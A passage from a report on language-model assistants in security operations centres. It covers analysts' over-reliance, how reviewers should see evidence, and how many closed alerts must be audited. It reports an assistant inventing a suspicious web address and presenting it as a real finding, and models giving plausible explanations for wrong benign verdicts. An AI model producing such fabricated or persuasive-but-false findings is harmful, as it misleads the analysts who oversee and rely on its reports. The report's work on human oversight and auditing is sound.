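On 26 tickets, the analysts also deleted the Companion's statement of uncertainty and closed the alert as benign. Fifteen alerts that went from uncertain to benign concerned Cloudflare tunnels, which make a machine inside a network reachable from the internet. Students at the university often set up such tunnels, so the analysts had good reason to expect a harmless explanation, but this does not show that any particular tunnel is harmless. One alert of this type included a request for the SOC to confirm that the traffic was legitimate, because a known attack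 group uses the same service. An analyst who closes it because students often set up tunnels is relying on unverified context, just as a model would be.

In another ticket about a tunnel, the Companion named a specific web address as suspicious, but the address appeared neither in the alert nor in any search result. The model had invented one that fitted the pattern in the alert, and nothing in the draft distinguished it from a real finding. The analyst discovered this only by asking where the address had come from.

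The researchers found one such invention in the 108 tickets. An analyst asked the Companion to explain its method or source on only one ticket, and analysts demanded the raw evidence on only six. On 91 tickets, analysts did not question, correct or redirect the Companion after starting the investigation. That may have been reasonable for routine alerts, but it means that reviewers cannot be relied on to question a model's output.

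### How review turns into assent

In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026 and asked them to rate five risks of using language models in a SOC. Participants rated over-reliance highest in almost every interview, mainly because it could lead to missed attacks. A few admitted that they did not always check a model's output.

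One SOC manager said people could see that the model works well, skip a review because it is easier, and then skip another, until the model is making decisions though nobody chose to let it. Others blamed time pressure, fatigue, or a weaker sense of responsibility when a person shares a decision with a machine. These are opinions, but they fit the Microsoft trial, in which every false benign verdict came with a plausible explanation.

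*The best defense against AI attacks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports on a SANS survey of 536 IT and security professionals. Two-thirds of practitioners said AI guidance had misdirected them at least once in the past year, and 9% said this had happened more than 20 times. These figures include only the mistakes people noticed.

A one-click button for accepting the model's verdict, like Elastic's, could make the problem worse. An analyst who disagrees still has to investigate and write an explanation, so agreeing is much less work. Neither the Microsoft trial nor the university study tested such a button, but both suggest where a model saves time.

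At the university, the three main users estimated that the Companion saved them 30–50% of their time on a ticket, mostly by collecting evidence from several systems and drafting the report. The median ticket still took them 8 to 21 minutes. In the Microsoft trial, analysts who saw verdicts took 51 seconds per email and those without AI took 57, a difference that could be due to chance. So the verdict itself saved little time when people still examined the evidence. If one-click closure cuts a review from minutes to seconds, much of the saving probably comes from people reading less.

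That may be acceptable for alerts on which a missed attack would do little harm. For others, a SOC could ask analysts to record a verdict before seeing the model's, and make escalating an alert as quick as closing it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research on automation and reports that deciding before seeing an AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. However, analysts then have to repeat some of the model's work.

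A second reviewer also helps less if both people have read the same draft. Several of Thurner's interviewees favoured having two people approve important decisions. But Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, found that students who used language models gave more uniform answers than those who did not. When asked to match defences to threats, everyone with a model paired redundancy (keeping spare systems or copies of data) with ransomware, compared with about 55% of those without one. The study had only 21 students in two groups, so it is weak evidence about professional analysts. Still, a second reviewer can offer a more independent opinion by starting from the original alert.

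Reviewers also need enough experience to recognise a mistake. Nath and colleagues point out that SOC staff expect models to take over much of the entry-level work where analysts learn to judge alerts. Some of Thurner's interviewees thought only experts could reliably spot a model's errors, while others considered the models most useful to junior staff. A SOC that hands all its routine triage to a model may therefore find it harder, after a few years, to recruit people who can check the model's work.

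### What a reviewer needs to see

An explanation helps a reviewer catch errors only if it makes checking easier. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations increased over-reliance in some settings but reduced it when verifying the AI's answer took much less effort than doing the task alone. A list of the claims behind the verdict, with the source of each, lets the reviewer check the reasoning, whereas a paragraph arguing that the Leeds employee is probably travelling gives them a reason to agree.

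The table shows what such a list might look like for the hypothetical Singapore sign-in.

| Claim | Source | Result of the check | Not established |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee is in Singapore this week | Slack message from the employee's account | Failed: the travel system shows no booking | Who wrote the message |
| The employee made the 9:40 sign-in | None: the model inferred it from the trip | Not checked | Which device was used |
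| The account downloaded no files after signing in | Search of the file log by email address | Invalid: the log identifies people by staff number | Whether the account downloaded anything |
| The 9:00 sign-in came from the employee's laptop | Sign-in log | Confirmed by the laptop's secret key | Whether someone was controlling the laptop remotely |

The only confirmed claim is about the Leeds sign-in, so nothing here justifies treating the Singapore sign-in as harmless. A summary of the same four claims could still make a benign verdict sound well supported.

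Each citation should link to the original record, because a model can invent citations. One of Thurner's interviewees warned that citations are not always reliable, and another warned that models can give sound reasoning for a wrong answer. Antipov similarly recommends giving the analyst the sequence of events, the original records and a list of what the investigation could not establish.

The analysts in the university study wanted to see evidence in its original form. They used the Companion on three tickets in the four weeks before the researchers added automatic screenshots of the pages it looked up, and on 105 afterwards. They kept at least some of the screenshots in 90% of the reports for those 105 tickets. The language model could produce only text, so it could not have fabricated the images. Other changes during the study may also have increased use.

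A screenshot shows that a lookup took place and what it returned, but not whether the result is relevant. In the Companion's one clear error among the seven disagreements, the VirusTotal entry was real and the malware was dangerous, but there was no evidence that the malware had been on the machine.

*LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* presents a broader checklist for SOC reports, based on 13 public guidelines and interviews with 15 practitioners. Its criteria include whether a report states its assumptions and limits, uses local context such as the purpose of a machine, and proposes specific next steps. The guidelines also call for enough detail about the investigation and its evidence to let a third party review it.

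Their system, MESSALA, uses a language model to score reports against this checklist and suggest improvements. The paper reports that MESSALA's scores match the views of veteran practitioners more closely than scores from existing model-based methods do. A SOC could use it to return incomplete reports before an analyst spends time on them. But MESSALA scores the quality of a report, and a clear, detailed report can still contain a benign verdict on a real attack, so a high score is never enough to justify closing an alert.

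### How many closures to audit

Suppose a share q of closed alerts are false dismissals. If an auditor checks n closures at random and recognises every attack among them, the chance of finding at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, the auditor therefore needs

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q)

In the main test by Tsegai and colleagues, 99.3% of AIDA's closures were correct, so about 0.7% were wrong. At that error rate, a reviewer would need to check at least 427 randomly chosen closures to have a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong closure. At 15 minutes each, that would take about 107 hours.

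The required number rises quickly as errors become rarer, or if the auditor misses some of them. The last column assumes that the auditor catches 54% of false dismissals, as did the analysts in Microsoft's trial who saw the agent's verdict.

| Share of closures that are wrong | Reviews needed if the auditor catches every error | Hours at 15 minutes each | Reviews needed if the auditor catches 54% |
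|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 149 | 37 | 276 |
| 0.7% | 427 | 107 | 792 |
| 0.2% | 1,497 | 374 | 2,773 |
| 0.02% | 14,978 | 3,745 | 27,737 |

The 0.7% comes from a test in which 18% of alerts were attacks. In a queue with 50 attacks among 10,000 alerts, AIDA would miss one or two at the same false-negative rate, so below 0.02% of its roughly 9,800 closures would be wrong. The SOC could recheck every closure in that queue and still learn little about AIDA's miss rate. To estimate it, the SOC would have to combine audits over a much longer period or test the system with simulated attacks.

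A random audit can also reveal that a SOC has a problem while missing most of the errors. Help Net Security's *Analysts got 19 minutes back every hour* (2026) reports that Stellar Cyber's triage system closed 8,047 alerts as confident false positives during 124 days of customer trials. If, for illustration, 0.7% of those closures were wrong, there would be about 56 false dismissals. A random audit of 427 closures would include about three of them and leave about 53 unexamined. To find the rest, the team would need to work out what the three had in common and search the other closures for it.

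If the audit finds no errors in 427 closures, the model may still have made some, but the SOC can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.7% of closures are wrong, provided the auditor would have recognised any errors.

A SOC can find more errors by focusing its reviews on risky closures, such as those that rely on messages from the suspected account or follow several searches that returned nothing. Suppose these make up a tenth of the 8,047 closures but contain half of the 56 errors. About 3.5% of them would be wrong, and reviewing 85 of them at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one error. The SOC should still audit some closures from the whole queue, because it can't estimate the overall error rate from the targeted sample and would miss unexpected kinds of mistake.

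An analyst auditing a sample of closed alerts may accept the model's verdicts too easily if they know it judged every alert benign. To avoid this, the SOC can mix the sampled alerts with new ones and hide the model's verdict and explanation until the analyst has decided.

The auditor should also gather new evidence where possible. The Hacker News' *One Missed Threat Per Week* (2026) describes a security vendor's memory scans for 82,000 alerts, which found 2,600 active infections. Security software had already marked 51% of the infected machines as "mitigated". The article doesn't give the total number of machines with that label, so its figures don't provide an error rate for closed cases. They show that a live scan can find infections on machines already marked as mitigated, which an auditor who only reread the records would miss.

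When an audit finds a false dismissal, the SOC should reopen the investigation and correct the stored case so the model does not use the wrong closure as a precedent. SecurityBrief describes a proposed process in which analysts review low-severity closures and use missed attacks to improve the detection rules. The process also relies on threat hunting, a search for intruders who have not triggered an alert.
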